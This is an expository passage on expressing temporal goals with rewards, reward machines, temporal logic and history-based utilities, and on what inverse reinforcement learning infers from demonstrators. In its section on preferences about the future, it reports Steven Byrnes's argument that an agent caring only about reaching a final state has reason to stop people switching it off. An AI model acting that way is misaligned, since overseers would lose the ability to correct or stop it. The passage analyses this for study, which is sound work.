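| Average of Markov rewards | long-run average per step | policies that differ only at the start |

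A reward machine can express the ranking that LTL cannot. Suppose three policies reach B after A in three moves, in five moves and never. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for reaching B after A gives returns of 0.81, 0.656 and 0. An LTL formula is either true or false of each trajectory, so at least two of the three policies must tie. A formula with a deadline of four moves separates the first policy from the other two, and one without a deadline separates the third from the other two, but no single formula does both. Subramani and colleagues prove that LTL cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment.

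In the reverse case, the agent at C goes to A with probability p and otherwise to B. If p is strictly between 0 and 1, the agent is certain to eventually achieve "A and later B", so the LTL formula gives a value of 1 to every such p and a value of 0 to p = 0 and p = 1.

No reward machine can match this ranking, because with discounting, a tiny change in p can change the expected return only slightly. If all the policies between the extremes had the same return, the extremes would have it too. With the tolerant automaton and γ = 0.9, the return is 0.57 at p = 0.5, 0.04 at p = 0.99 and 0 at p = 1. Whether this mismatch is a defect depends on the designer, since one who wants quick results has good reason to prefer p = 0.5 to p = 0.99.

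Subramani and colleagues compare only policies that are stationary in the original environment, because common learning algorithms produce such policies. This leaves out much of what makes reward machines useful. In the junction, the policy that goes to A and then to B needs the memory state to choose its moves, so they don't rank it. They report that many, but not all, of their results also hold for history-dependent policies.

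They conclude that no formalism is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current techniques. They suspect that none of the formalisms at the top of their ordering, which can express everything that those below can, is tractable in general. Designers therefore have to choose a formalism to suit the goal.

### "Add it to the state space"

The construction's success suggests an objection to the criticism of Markov rewards. If a modeller can always add the relevant history to the state, the problem in the junction came from a badly chosen state, not from the rewards. Kasenberg and colleagues consider this objection, which people who use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to learn norms might raise. In their example, a robot should give care only while it has the patient's consent, but the model's state doesn't record whether it has that consent.

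Kasenberg and colleagues accept that adding the patient's current consent to the state would solve the example, but they reply that someone trying to learn an unknown norm doesn't know beforehand what to add. A designer who writes the goal down can derive from it what history the state must record, as Bacchus and colleagues do, but an observer has to choose the states before finding out what the goal is. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that anyone who still thinks inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is sufficient must be relying on at least one of three assumptions.

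Adding the relevant history to the state could work if the designers foresaw every relevant fact. Kasenberg and colleagues allow that designers may manage this in narrow domains, but think they almost certainly won't where agents have to deal with people in general. They add that knowing which parts of the history matter is virtually the same as knowing the norm, which would make IRL unnecessary.

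The second claim is too strong. Even if the state records whether the agent has visited A, the demonstrator may want A before B, want B only if it has not visited A, or not care about A at all. An observer using IRL would still have to infer which of these is true and how much the demonstrator would give up for it. Similarly, an observer who can see from a hospital's records whether a patient consented still has to learn whether the carers respect consent. Foreseeing which facts might matter is easier than knowing the norm, and is often realistic in a setting with established records. But the first claim holds, because if the observer leaves the relevant fact out of the state, no choice of rewards can recover it.

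The only safe way to ensure that the state includes everything that could be relevant is to treat the whole history as the state. Kasenberg and colleagues reject this as intractable because the agent would never be in the same state twice and the number of states would be infinite. Pitis's worry applies here too, since past behaviour reveals almost nothing about future behaviour if every history counts as a new state.

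One compromise is to record only a fixed list of events, but the number of memory states needed grows quickly as the list gets longer. Recording which of ten events have happened takes 1,024 memory states, and recording the order in which they first happened takes 9,864,101. Neither record would show that someone withdrew their consent and then gave it again, unless the list included giving consent again as a separate event.

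*The agent will learn what to remember along with the reward.* Kasenberg and colleagues consider this a real solution and say their own approach, which looks for an LTL formula that explains the behaviour, already works this way. Each candidate formula comes with an automaton that stores exactly the history the formula needs. They accept that other methods might also work, such as recurrent neural networks, but worry that the internal memory these networks learn would be too hard to interpret for ethical purposes.

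Xu and colleagues show that an agent can learn the automaton in the easier case where it receives the rewards. Their agent tries sequences of events to see what rewards follow, builds an automaton that fits the results, and revises it when a new reward contradicts it. They prove that the agent almost surely converges to an optimal policy if each attempt at the task can last long enough. Someone watching a demonstrator has less information, because they see only the actions and can't test what reward a sequence would bring.

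Under this third possibility, the objection is partly right. A Markov reward on the right enlarged state can express the goal, so the problem comes from fixing the state in advance rather than from using rewards. IRL would then have to infer the states as well as the reward, whereas the standard method takes the states as given.

Kasenberg and colleagues consider a second objection, that their method depends on someone supplying the propositions that describe morally relevant signals, such as "consent given". They accept this and reply that IRL usually depends on a given set of features too. Reward machines also depend on supplied propositions, through the labelling function. If it labels a patient's nod of greeting as consent, the memory state will be wrong from then on, and a carer that follows the best policy for the pairs will give the treatment without consent.

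## Does a utility function over whole histories solve the problem?

A utility function over whole trajectories can express "A before B", but if any trajectory can have any utility, then every possible behavior is optimal under some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to every trajectory in which each action is the one the agent's policy picks at that point, and 0 to all other trajectories. The agent's expected utility is then 1, the highest possible, even if its actions have uncertain results.

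In the junction, an agent that visits A and then B maximises a utility function that gives 1 to AB. An agent that visits B first maximises one that gives 1 to BA, and a broken robot that never leaves C maximises one that gives 1 to staying at C. Someone who means to visit A first but forgets also maximises some utility function, but that function doesn't describe what they wanted.

This triviality argument has been central to a debate about advanced AI, in which an agent is "coherent" if its preferences satisfy axioms like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. The page credits the point to the AI researcher Rohin Shah.

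### What an observer loses

A utility function over histories makes an agent's preferences harder to infer from its choices. If an agent makes two round trips from C, each to A or B, there are 24 ways to rank AA, AB, BA and BB without ties. A Markov reward with γ strictly between 0 and 1 allows only two of them. If a trip to A earns more than a trip to B, the ranking is AA, AB, BA, BB, and if it earns less, the ranking is the reverse. An observer who learns that the agent prefers AA to AB can work out the rest. A utility function over histories allows all 24 rankings. An observer who sees the agent choose AB learns that AB comes first, but the other three can still come in any of six orders. If an obstacle then rules out AB, the observer can't predict whether the agent will choose AA or BA.

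A new map causes the same difficulty. Suppose a direct passage opens between A and B, so that the agent can go C, A, B. A utility function that gives 1 to C, A, C, B and 0 to every other trajectory gives the new route 0. Another function that fits the old behaviour equally well gives it 1. Someone who knows that the agent wants A before B can predict that it will accept the new route, but the old behaviour alone doesn't determine whether it will.

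The observer also can no longer show that the agent's choices contradict each other. Suppose the agent strictly prefers AB to BA on Monday, and BA to AB on Tuesday. If the outcomes are single days' trips, it has changed its mind or made a mistake. But if the outcomes are whole histories, Tuesday's options include Monday's trip, so they differ from Monday's options. An agent never faces the same choice with the same past twice, so no two of its choices can conflict.

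The axioms still rule out some preferences if an experimenter can offer the same trajectories in different lotteries. For example, the agent that wanted the right order at least half the time violated independence even though its outcomes were whole trajectories. But a defender of that agent could include the offered lottery in the description of the history. No two lotteries would then share an outcome, so the agent's choices would no longer violate independence.

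### Paying to go round in circles

The best-known argument for coherence is the money pump. Suppose an agent would pay £1 to be at B instead of A, £1 to be at C instead of B, and £1 to be at A instead of C. A driver who sells it a ride from A to B, then to C, then back to A leaves it where it started with £3 less. If the agent cares only about where it ends up and how much money it has, it is worse off by its own standards.

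The argument fails if the agent cares about histories, because staying at A and going round the circuit are different histories, and the agent may think the circuit is worth £3. People aren't considered irrational for paying for a fairground ride, even though they also end up where they started with less money.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's argument that maximising some utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

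Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. She defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and she claims that coherence arguments imply a force towards it, which is weaker than saying that they logically require it. Such a force could arise in at least two ways. An agent that cares even partly about where it ends up and how much money it has left has a reason to stop paying for circuits, and a training process that grades agents on later results would tend to weed out those that keep paying. But both depend on someone caring about results, which the axioms don't require.

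### Simple goals

Allowing only simple utility functions is one way to make the claim that an agent maximizes utility informative again. A function that assigns 1 to exactly what the agent did and 0 to everything else takes as long to describe as the record of the agent's behaviour, so it explains nothing. A function with a short description is less likely to fit a long record by chance.

Suppose each outing is a choice between A and B. There are about 1.1 trillion possible records of 40 outings (2⁴⁰), but only about a million 20-bit descriptions (2²⁰). If each description makes just one record best, at most about one record in a million has a description of that length. An observer who finds such a short description has therefore learned something. With ten outings there are 1,024 possible records, and 20 bits are more than enough to describe each one.

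Many goals make a large number of records equally good, so they are easier to satisfy by accident. For example, nearly half of all records of 40 outings start with A and include B later. An agent choosing at random would therefore appear to want A before B almost half the time, so an observer would need to watch it start over several times to rule out luck.

Simplicity also depends on the language used. "Treat only after consent" is short in a language with a word for consent but very long in one that describes only the positions of people and objects. And a simple utility function needn't be sensible, since "stay at C" is simpler than "A before B". Some learning methods limit complexity by giving simpler formulas a higher prior probability. Limiting complexity makes claims about an agent's goals testable, but it doesn't show that the agent cares about results.

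### Preferences about the future

Another way to restore content is to assume that agents care only about future states. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes separates preferences about future states from all other preferences. He connects the money-pump argument to the first kind, citing a 2017 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Agents that have preferences about future states but don't act as if they were maximising a utility function over those states will satisfy their preferences less well than they could.

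Byrnes originally called the other kind "preferences over trajectories", but changed the wording because it confused readers. The broader category also includes a preference for acting in a certain way, such as never lying, whatever the results.

He is interested in corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. He doubts that an agent that cares only about future states can be corrigible, because he sees people's ability to switch it off as a feature of how events unfold, not of the state they lead to. An agent that cares only about reaching a certain final state has a reason to stop people from switching it off before it gets there.

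Restricting preferences to future states would make the money pump work again, but it would also bring back the original problem, because the agent could no longer care about a visit to A that leaves no trace.

An agent can have both kinds of preference. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 for ending at B and another 5 if it visits A before B, and loses 1 for each move. The route C, A, C, B is then worth 12, and the route C, B is worth 9. If the trip to A takes eight extra moves instead of two, the longer route is worth only 6, and the agent goes straight to B. An observer who varied the length of the detour could measure how much the agent cares about the order. But the observer would have to assume that the agent cares only about order, final place and number of moves. Without an assumption like this, each detour is a separate history with its own utility.

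### How finely to describe an outcome

Economists and philosophers were arguing about how much of the past belongs in an outcome long before the debate about AI. The economist Peter Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, represents decisions as trees, in which some branchings are choices and others are matters of chance. Each path through a tree has a history of ethically relevant consequences, which he sums up as a single consequence at the end of the path. He makes three requirements of an ethical theory:

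- *Unrestricted domain*: it makes recommendations for every finite decision tree.
- *Consistency*: at any point in a tree, it makes the same recommendation whether that point is part of a larger tree or the start of a new one.
- *Consequentialism*: if two trees make the same probability distributions over consequences available, it recommends the same ones in both.

Hammond shows that such a theory's ranking of lotteries must be complete and transitive, and must satisfy independence. If its recommendations also vary continuously with the probabilities, it must recommend maximising expected utility.

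Whether Hammond's theory can accommodate the junction goal depends, as with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, on what the modeller counts as an outcome. If only the final place counts, an agent at C with one move left faces the same tree whether or not it has visited A, so it must make the same choice. If the outcome also includes the visit to A, the theory can accommodate the goal.

He explicitly allows for cases like promises. He argues that an earlier plan has no force when the time comes to act unless the agent remembers it as an ethically relevant resolution. In that case, the history should include the resolution and whether the agent honours it.

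Amartya Sen objected that even with a very broad notion of consequences, judging acts by their consequences could still differ from an ethics of duties and rights that takes consequences into account. Hammond replies that one can always remove this difference by counting whatever is missing as a consequence. He admits that this makes consequentialism a tautology, which has meaning only once someone specifies what counts as a consequence. He would rather argue about what should count, which is the important question for temporal goals.

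### Risks that came to nothing

Mark Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends people whose preferences violate independence. In his view, a risk that someone has already borne can still matter to what they should do next, even if the outcome they risked never happened.

A familiar example is a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. If the only outcomes are "the girl gets it" and "the boy gets it", expected utility can't explain this preference, because the two outcomes are equally good and the toss is worth their average, which is no better than either. Once the coin has picked the girl, the mother again has to choose between giving a child the treat and tossing a coin, so it seems she should toss again, and keep tossing forever.

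On Machina's view, she can stop after one toss because the boy has had his chance. Her choice then depends on a past risk, which violates Hammond's consequentialism if the consequences include only who gets the treat. Hammond would add the toss to the consequence. If "a child gets the treat after a fair toss" has utility 1 and "a child gets it without a toss" has utility 0, tossing once is best and tossing again gains nothing.

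Both accounts recommend the same behaviour here, but differ over whether the past belongs in the outcome or in the rule for choosing. Hammond still rejects preferences that violate independence once the consequences are properly described. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), he argues that such preferences are irrational because they lead people into consequences they could have known they would regret.

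The visit to A is part of the trajectory, so a utility function over histories can express "A before B" without Machina's more permissive view. Only goals about what might have happened raise the question of whether to adopt that view. In Pitis's example, the careless carer's patient had in fact agreed, so someone who blames the carer is objecting to a risk that never materialised. The modeller can represent this objection by recording whether the carer checked, but then has to decide how many other unrealised possibilities to record.

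### Which differences justify a preference

Hammond (2022) repeats an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would raise the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and he concludes that he was about to make a mistake.

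Under a utility function over histories, the car buyer's preferences could be consistent. Buying a radio with the car and buying one later are different histories, so he can value the radio at more than $93.85 in the first and less in the second. But he himself regards his first inclination, to buy the radio with the car, as an error, and a theory that always lets us redescribe the options can't classify it as one.

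In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, the philosopher John Broome (1993) uses this kind of redescription to argue against moderate Humeanism, the popular view that reason requires people's preferences to be coherent but doesn't otherwise restrict them. Broome argues that this view is unstable, because if any difference between two outcomes can make them count as distinct, then no pattern of preference is incoherent and reason requires nothing. To avoid this, a moderate Humean has to say that some differences don't justify a preference, so that it is irrational to prefer one outcome to another when they differ only in those ways. But that restricts what people may prefer beyond requiring coherence, which moderate Humeanism says reason doesn't do.

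Broome proposes distinguishing two outcomes only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Under this test, it matters whether a patient agreed to an injection before or after receiving it, but usually not whether the injection took place on an even or odd second. The test allows temporal goals without allowing every possible preference. But someone has to judge which differences count, and people disagree. One person might consider it an important duty to visit a grave before a wedding, while another sees no reason to care.

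*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* replies that Broome's argument doesn't undermine moderate Humeanism. It argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a decision problem already includes everything that matters to the agent, and that coherence has content relative to that description. This reply is reasonable for someone analysing their own decision, since they can say what matters to them. An observer could ask them and might get an honest answer, but couldn't determine what matters to them from their choices alone.

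### A small memory as a middle way

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list two limits of reward and utility functions. Markov rewards can't express preferences that extend over time, and an observer can't identify someone's utility function from their choices without assuming more structure. Letting utilities depend on the whole history removes the first limit but makes the second worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest temporal logics and reward machines, which add memory in a definite form.

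Suppose a machine has two memory states, which record whether the agent has visited A, and each state has one reward for a trip to A and another for a trip to B, for four rewards in total. If the agent makes two trips, these rewards can produce any of the 24 rankings of AB, BA, AA and BB, so the machine is no more informative than a utility function over histories. If the agent makes ten trips, the same four rewards must determine the utilities of 1,024 sequences.

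This also makes planning much easier, because an agent that uses only the memory state and the number of outings left has far fewer decisions to work out than one that decides separately for every history.

| Outings | Possible sequences | Decisions using the whole history | Decisions using two memory states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 19 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 1,073,741,823 | 59 |

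An observer can test a machine like this. Its memory state is "A visited" after both AA and BA, so with the same number of outings left, the agent must have the same preferences about what to do next. If the agent consistently goes to B after AA but avoids B after BA, and isn't indifferent, the machine is wrong. The agent might have the strict goal, which needs another memory state to record failure.

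The limit on size is essential. Xu and colleagues proved that a large enough automaton can produce any history-dependent reward with finitely many values if attempts have a maximum length, so knowing that some reward machine explains an agent's behaviour is almost as uninformative as knowing that some utility function does. There are many possible machines even at small sizes. With two events, A and B, there are 16 ways to update two memory states, 729 ways to update three and 65,536 ways to update four, although many of these differ only in how they label the states. An observer should therefore add a memory state only when it explains enough new behaviour to justify the extra freedom.

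A size limit still leaves another ambiguity. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a preference for simpler models can't rule out that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. An agent that always chooses AB may be maximising a reward for AB or minimising a reward for everything else, and both explanations need the same memory. To choose between them, the observer has to assume that people are at least roughly trying to get what they want.

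Small automata are a principled compromise for an observer, who can use them to express many goals about order and still make predictions that could be wrong. Limited memory is also a reasonable assumption about people, who don't remember every detail of their past. However, the size of a machine doesn't show whether its goal makes sense. A carer who treats anyone who has ever consented needs two memory states per patient, and so does a carer who treats only patients who have consented an odd number of times. Choosing between those descriptions still depends on a judgement about what people have reason to care about.

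## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer from someone with a temporal goal?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) returns a reward function even when the demonstrator has a goal that no Markov reward can express. Which function it returns depends on how the method treats behaviour that its rewards can't explain. The most popular methods treat such behaviour as random variation.

### Matching visit counts

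Many rewards make the same behaviour optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere, so an observer needs a way to choose between them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses a probability model to choose. A trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards of the states it visits, and its probability is proportional to exp(reward). Two trajectories with the same reward are therefore equally likely, and an extra reward of 1 makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

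They then look for rewards under which the model visits each state as often, on average, as the demonstrator did. Many probability distributions match these counts. Ziebart and colleagues pick the one with the highest entropy (the most spread out) because it adds no preference that the counts don't require. The exponential formula follows from this choice. To find the rewards, an algorithm starts with a guess, lowers the reward of states the model visits too often, raises the reward of states it visits too rarely, and stops when the counts match.

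If the demonstrator's true reward is a sum over states of this kind, an agent that matches the counts is guaranteed to earn as much reward as the demonstrator on average, even if the fitted rewards are wrong.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, counting 22 features of roads and turns instead of visits to single states. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72 per cent for a route chosen by expected travel time. Scoring a route by adding up scores for its road segments is a reasonable model of driving to one destination. But Ziebart and colleagues discarded about 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too noisy or too cyclic. This could have removed trips with ordered goals, because a driver who collects something from one street before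 going to another may well pass the same junction twice. The test is therefore weak evidence about goals that involve order.

Later versions use causal entropy, which lets each choice depend only on what the demonstrator could know at the time. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the most popular form of IRL, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still uses it. When every move has only one possible result, as in the junction, the causal version is equivalent to the 2008 method.

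### A demonstrator who always goes to A and then B

Suppose the demonstrator makes two round trips from C every day, always to A first and then to B. Let a be the reward for visiting A and b the reward for visiting B. Every sequence passes through C equally often, so the reward for C doesn't affect how the sequences compare.

| Visits | Reward | Probability if a = 1, b = 0 | Probability if a = b |
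|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2a | 53% | 25% |
| AB | a + b | 20% | 25% |
| BA | a + b | 20% | 25% |
| BB | 2b | 7% | 25% |

The demonstrator visits A once a day and B once a day. With a = 1 and b = 0, the model visits A 1.46 times on average, so the algorithm lowers a and raises b. The counts match only when a and b are equal, which gives each sequence a probability of 1/4.

No other choice of a and b does better. The model goes to A with the same probability p on each trip, so AB has probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. BA always has the same probability as AB because it contains the same visits.

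An observer who trusts this fit will conclude that the demonstrator likes A and B equally and doesn't care which comes first. An agent that copies the fitted model achieves the goal a quarter of the time. All four sequences earn the same fitted reward, so an agent that maximises it will succeed or fail depending on how it breaks ties.

More data do not help, because the person averages one visit to each place per day whether we observe one day or a thousand. Someone who always goes to B first produces the same averages, and so does someone who tosses a coin each morning to choose between visiting A twice and visiting B twice. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore fits the same reward to all three people.

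The guarantee still holds, because the copying agent earns a + b on average, just as the demonstrator does, for any rewards attached to the places. But it doesn't help here, because the demonstrator's goal isn't a reward attached to places.

Gleave and Toyer discount later visits, so the earlier visit to A counts for more. With γ = 0.9, the fitted model goes to A on about 55 per cent of trips. Its most likely sequence, at about 30 per cent, is AA, which the demonstrator never chooses. AB and BA remain tied at about 25 per cent each.

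### When a necessary visit looks like a cost

The fit can be worse if arriving at B ends the task and there is no limit on the number of trips. Suppose the demonstrator again goes to A once and then to B, and let a now be the reward for a round trip to A. Without discounting, the probability of making n trips to A before going to B is proportional to exp(na). These values have a finite sum only if a is negative, so the method has to assign a negative reward to each round trip to A.

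To match the demonstrator's single visit to A, a must be about −0.69. The model then goes straight to B half the time, visits A once a quarter of the time, and visits it twice an eighth of the time. Copying the model achieves the goal half the time, since any visit to A before B is enough. But an agent that maximises the fitted reward always goes straight to B, skipping the demonstrator's deliberate detour to A, so it never achieves the goal.

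### Adding one bit of memory

These failures come from counting only visits to places, not from the maximum-entropy principle. Gleave and Toyer point out that Ziebart and colleagues also developed a more general version of the causal method, with features that can describe whole trajectories.

Suppose the observer adds one bit of memory that records whether the agent has visited A, and counts visits to B separately when the bit is on. Let w be the extra reward for a visit to B after A. Of the four possible sequences of two trips, only AB contains such a visit. If the other rewards are equal, the probability of AB is exp(w)/(exp(w) + 3).

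| w | Probability of AB |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 6 | 99% |

Because the demonstrator never gets the order wrong, the algorithm keeps raising w, and the probability of AB approaches 1. If the demonstrator made mistakes on 5 per cent of days, split equally among the other three sequences, w would settle at about 4.

This repair is easy for someone who knows the goal, but Kasenberg and colleagues objected that an observer may not know what to add. A different bit, which records whether the agent has finished its first trip, fits the same data just as well. The observer could then reward A on the first trip and B on any later one.

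The two explanations make different predictions in new situations. Suppose the agent has time for three trips, but the path to A is closed during the first, so it goes to B. With the "A visited" bit, the best continuation is to go to A and then B, while with the "first trip finished" bit, it is to go to B on both remaining trips.

### The care robot

Kasenberg and colleagues tested IRL on a simulated task in which a robot should give care exactly when the person wants it. At each step, the person gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal, so the robot must act on the most recent signal.

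The state records whether the robot gave care at the previous step, whether the person is giving consent now, and whether the person is withdrawing it now. The person never gives and withdraws consent at once, so there are six states. The robot has two actions, giving care and not giving it.

Kasenberg and colleagues ran 500 trials. In each, a planner that was given the rule demonstrated it in 30 trajectories of 30 steps. A standard IRL program inferred a reward for each of the six states and computed a policy from those rewards. The robot then followed that policy for another 30 trajectories of the same length. In every trial, it chose the wrong action in 30 to 70 per cent of steps, either giving care without consent or failing to give it when the person wanted it.

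Lack of memory can't fully explain this, though Kasenberg and colleagues attribute it to that because the state doesn't contain the person's current wishes. The state does contain the robot's last action, so the robot can follow the rule perfectly after the first signal by obeying any signal it receives and otherwise repeating its last action. This policy depends only on which of the six states the robot is in, so a Markov reward can make it optimal by giving 1 for the policy's action in each state and 0 for the other action.

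The program couldn't find such a reward because it attached rewards only to states, not to actions. In the next state, the robot's choice affects only whether it has just given care, because the signals come at random whatever it does. So if giving care is worthwhile in one state, it is worthwhile in all of them, and the best policy is either to always give care or to never give it. Either policy is wrong about half the time, which fits the results.

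The robot's last action is an unreliable substitute for memory, though. If the robot makes one mistake, it repeats it until the next signal, which takes five steps on average. If the state recorded only the current signals, the robot would fail whatever the type of reward. Four in five steps have no signal, and on those steps the last signal is equally likely to have been consent or withdrawal. Any policy that depends only on the current signal would therefore be wrong in at least 40 per cent of steps on average, once the first signal has come.

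The experiment shows that IRL can go badly wrong on an ordinary rule about consent, but it is much weaker evidence about IRL in general. Kasenberg and colleagues designed the task with a state that left out the person's wishes, so the result can't show how often designers leave out such facts in practice. They also used only one program and one set of features. They expected that their own method, which infers rules in temporal logic, could find this rule in principle but would take a long time, so the experiment doesn't show that this method would do better in practice.

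The earlier example by Arnold and colleagues, in which the agent has to alternate between the two ends of a row of three states, is less realistic but shows the role of memory more clearly, because rewards for actions don't help there. Arnold and colleagues didn't simulate it, but the maximum-entropy fit is easy to work out. An alternating demonstrator visits both ends equally often, so the fit gives them equal rewards and the model is equally likely to go either way from the middle. Its chance of making ten correct turns in a row is one in 1,024.

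### When order looks like error

Ziebart and colleagues note that no single reward may make the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than the alternatives, because the demonstrator may make mistakes or the model may capture only part of the relevant state. Their method uses the same randomness to account for both, which, as Gleave and Toyer explain, gives any set of demonstrations some probability. The algorithm can therefore fit a reward to demonstrations that follow a rule about order without any sign that the model is missing part of the state.

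Suppose a carer follows a strict rule of giving injections only after the patient has agreed. The carer refuses to give one at nine o'clock, then gives it at ten, once the patient has agreed. If the observer's states describe only the patient's health, the carer seems to make opposite choices in the same situation. The observer might wrongly conclude that the carer is unreliable or hardly cares whether the patient gets the injection.

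A more sophisticated model of human error doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Suppose an observer of the junction still attaches rewards to places but allows for boredom. The observer can then explain AB perfectly by assuming that the demonstrator likes A best but tires of it after one visit. If the observer regards boredom as a weakness to correct, an assistant built on this model would take the demonstrator to A twice. That would prevent the demonstrator from achieving their goal, even though the model fits their behavior better than a coin toss does.

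### Separating goals from planning errors

The boredom example is one case of a general difficulty. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns that reward into behaviour and includes all the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer has to infer both from the behaviour alone.

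Mindermann and Armstrong prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. They assume the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every state, so more observations can't help. They define policies that depend only on the state, but note that the state can include the whole history, so the result also covers temporal goals.

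In the junction, at least four explanations fit someone who always chooses AB:

- They want A before B and plan well.
- They want to avoid A before B and always do the opposite of what they want.
- They want nothing and act from habit.
- They want to make each particular move they make, with no further aim.

Choosing the simplest explanation would not reliably lead the observer to the right one. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The last two explanations add very little to that description, so they are almost as short as any explanation can be. The second is about as long as the first, since it only reverses both the reward and the planner.

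Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is probably longer than the empty ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to specify the size of this effect for each kind of good. Their proof about the empty explanations depends on using a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

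They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these. But people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that they already share some such assumptions.

This problem is different from the one in the maximum-entropy fit. Assuming that the demonstrator is roughly rational rules out the explanation that they always do the opposite of what they want, but an observer who can only attach rewards to places must still give AB and BA equal reward. A goal language that can express order would let the observer reward them differently, but it wouldn't rule out a demonstrator who wants the opposite order and always fails to get it. The observer therefore needs both such a language and an assumption about how people pursue their goals.

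### Small errors in the observer's model

Inference can still go wrong in other ways, even with a suitable language for goals and a sensible assumption about rationality. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study how wrong an observer's model of behaviour can be before the fitted reward misleads. Their two tests are whether the fitted reward has the same optimal policies as the true one and whether it ranks all policies the same way.

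If the observer assumes that the demonstrator always acts optimally, the model tolerates no error by either test. Boltzmann rationality tolerates more error. The observer still infers the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best actions most often. The full ranking is right only if the observer's sole mistake is about β, which controls how reliably the demonstrator picks the best option. If the ranking has to be right, maximum causal entropy tolerates only an error in how much weight the demonstrator gives to randomness.

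None of these models guarantees the right optimal policies if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that even a tiny error can matter. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where rewards 0.5 apart are almost unrelated. They show that no bound below 0.5 holds for the distance between the inferred reward and the true one, however close the assumed discount factor is to the true discount factor.

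The potentials that designers use to reward progress help explain this. Adding them leaves the optimal policies unchanged only if they are applied with the right γ. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 can't distinguish rewards that differ only by such potentials. But if the true γ is 0.91, adding the potentials acts like a penalty of 0.01 times the potential of the new state. If that potential is 1,000, the penalty is 10, which could easily outweigh the real reward.

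These are worst cases, and an algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards may never return rewards this extreme. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards can remove some of the counterexamples. They also prove that a very small change in the observed behaviour can produce a large error in the fitted reward, but note that the proof uses rewards close to zero, which they consider unlikely. They recommend caution in using IRL to learn people's preferences, and suggest checking the fitted rewards carefully and combining behaviour with other sources of information.

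Skalse and Abate assume that the demonstrator has a true Markov reward and follows a stationary policy. When the states are places, someone who wants A before B violates both assumptions, so there is no true Markov reward for the fitted reward to approximate. The fit fails in the junction example even if the observer knows the discount factor and the effect of every move.

Adding the right memory to the state makes both assumptions reasonable again, but the other errors can then matter. For instance, mistaking a nod of greeting for consent is an error in the transition probabilities of the enlarged process, and the standard models aren't reliably robust to such errors.

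### Noticing that something is missing

An observer can at least find out that the past matters. Under the maximum-entropy fit, the chance of seeing AB on ten days in a row is about one in a million, so more data can expose the problem even though they don't improve the fit. The observer can also check directly by comparing what the demonstrator does at C before and after visiting A. If the choices differ consistently, a stationary policy over places is the wrong model.

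This check doesn't show which part of the past matters, or why. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) uses the same entropy principle to infer specifications instead of rewards, so it can infer goals about order. But the observer may also need to see the demonstrator in a new situation. Boredom and the goal "A before B" both predict AB when there is time for exactly two trips. If there is time for a third trip and the option to stay at C, a demonstrator who was bored with A might go back to A, while one who only wanted A before B has no reason to go anywhere.

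## Can temporal goals be learned from behaviour?

An observer can look for a temporal goal by searching formulas in a language that can express it, such as linear temporal logic, instead of searching rewards over states. This requires demonstrations, a set of candidate formulas and a way to score the formulas. Fit alone is a poor score, because the formula "anything may happen" fits every demonstration. A useful score favours formulas that the demonstrator satisfies and most other behaviour doesn't.

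### Doing better than chance

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compare p, the share of demonstrations that satisfy a specification, with q, the probability that random actions would satisfy it. For n demonstrations, the score is

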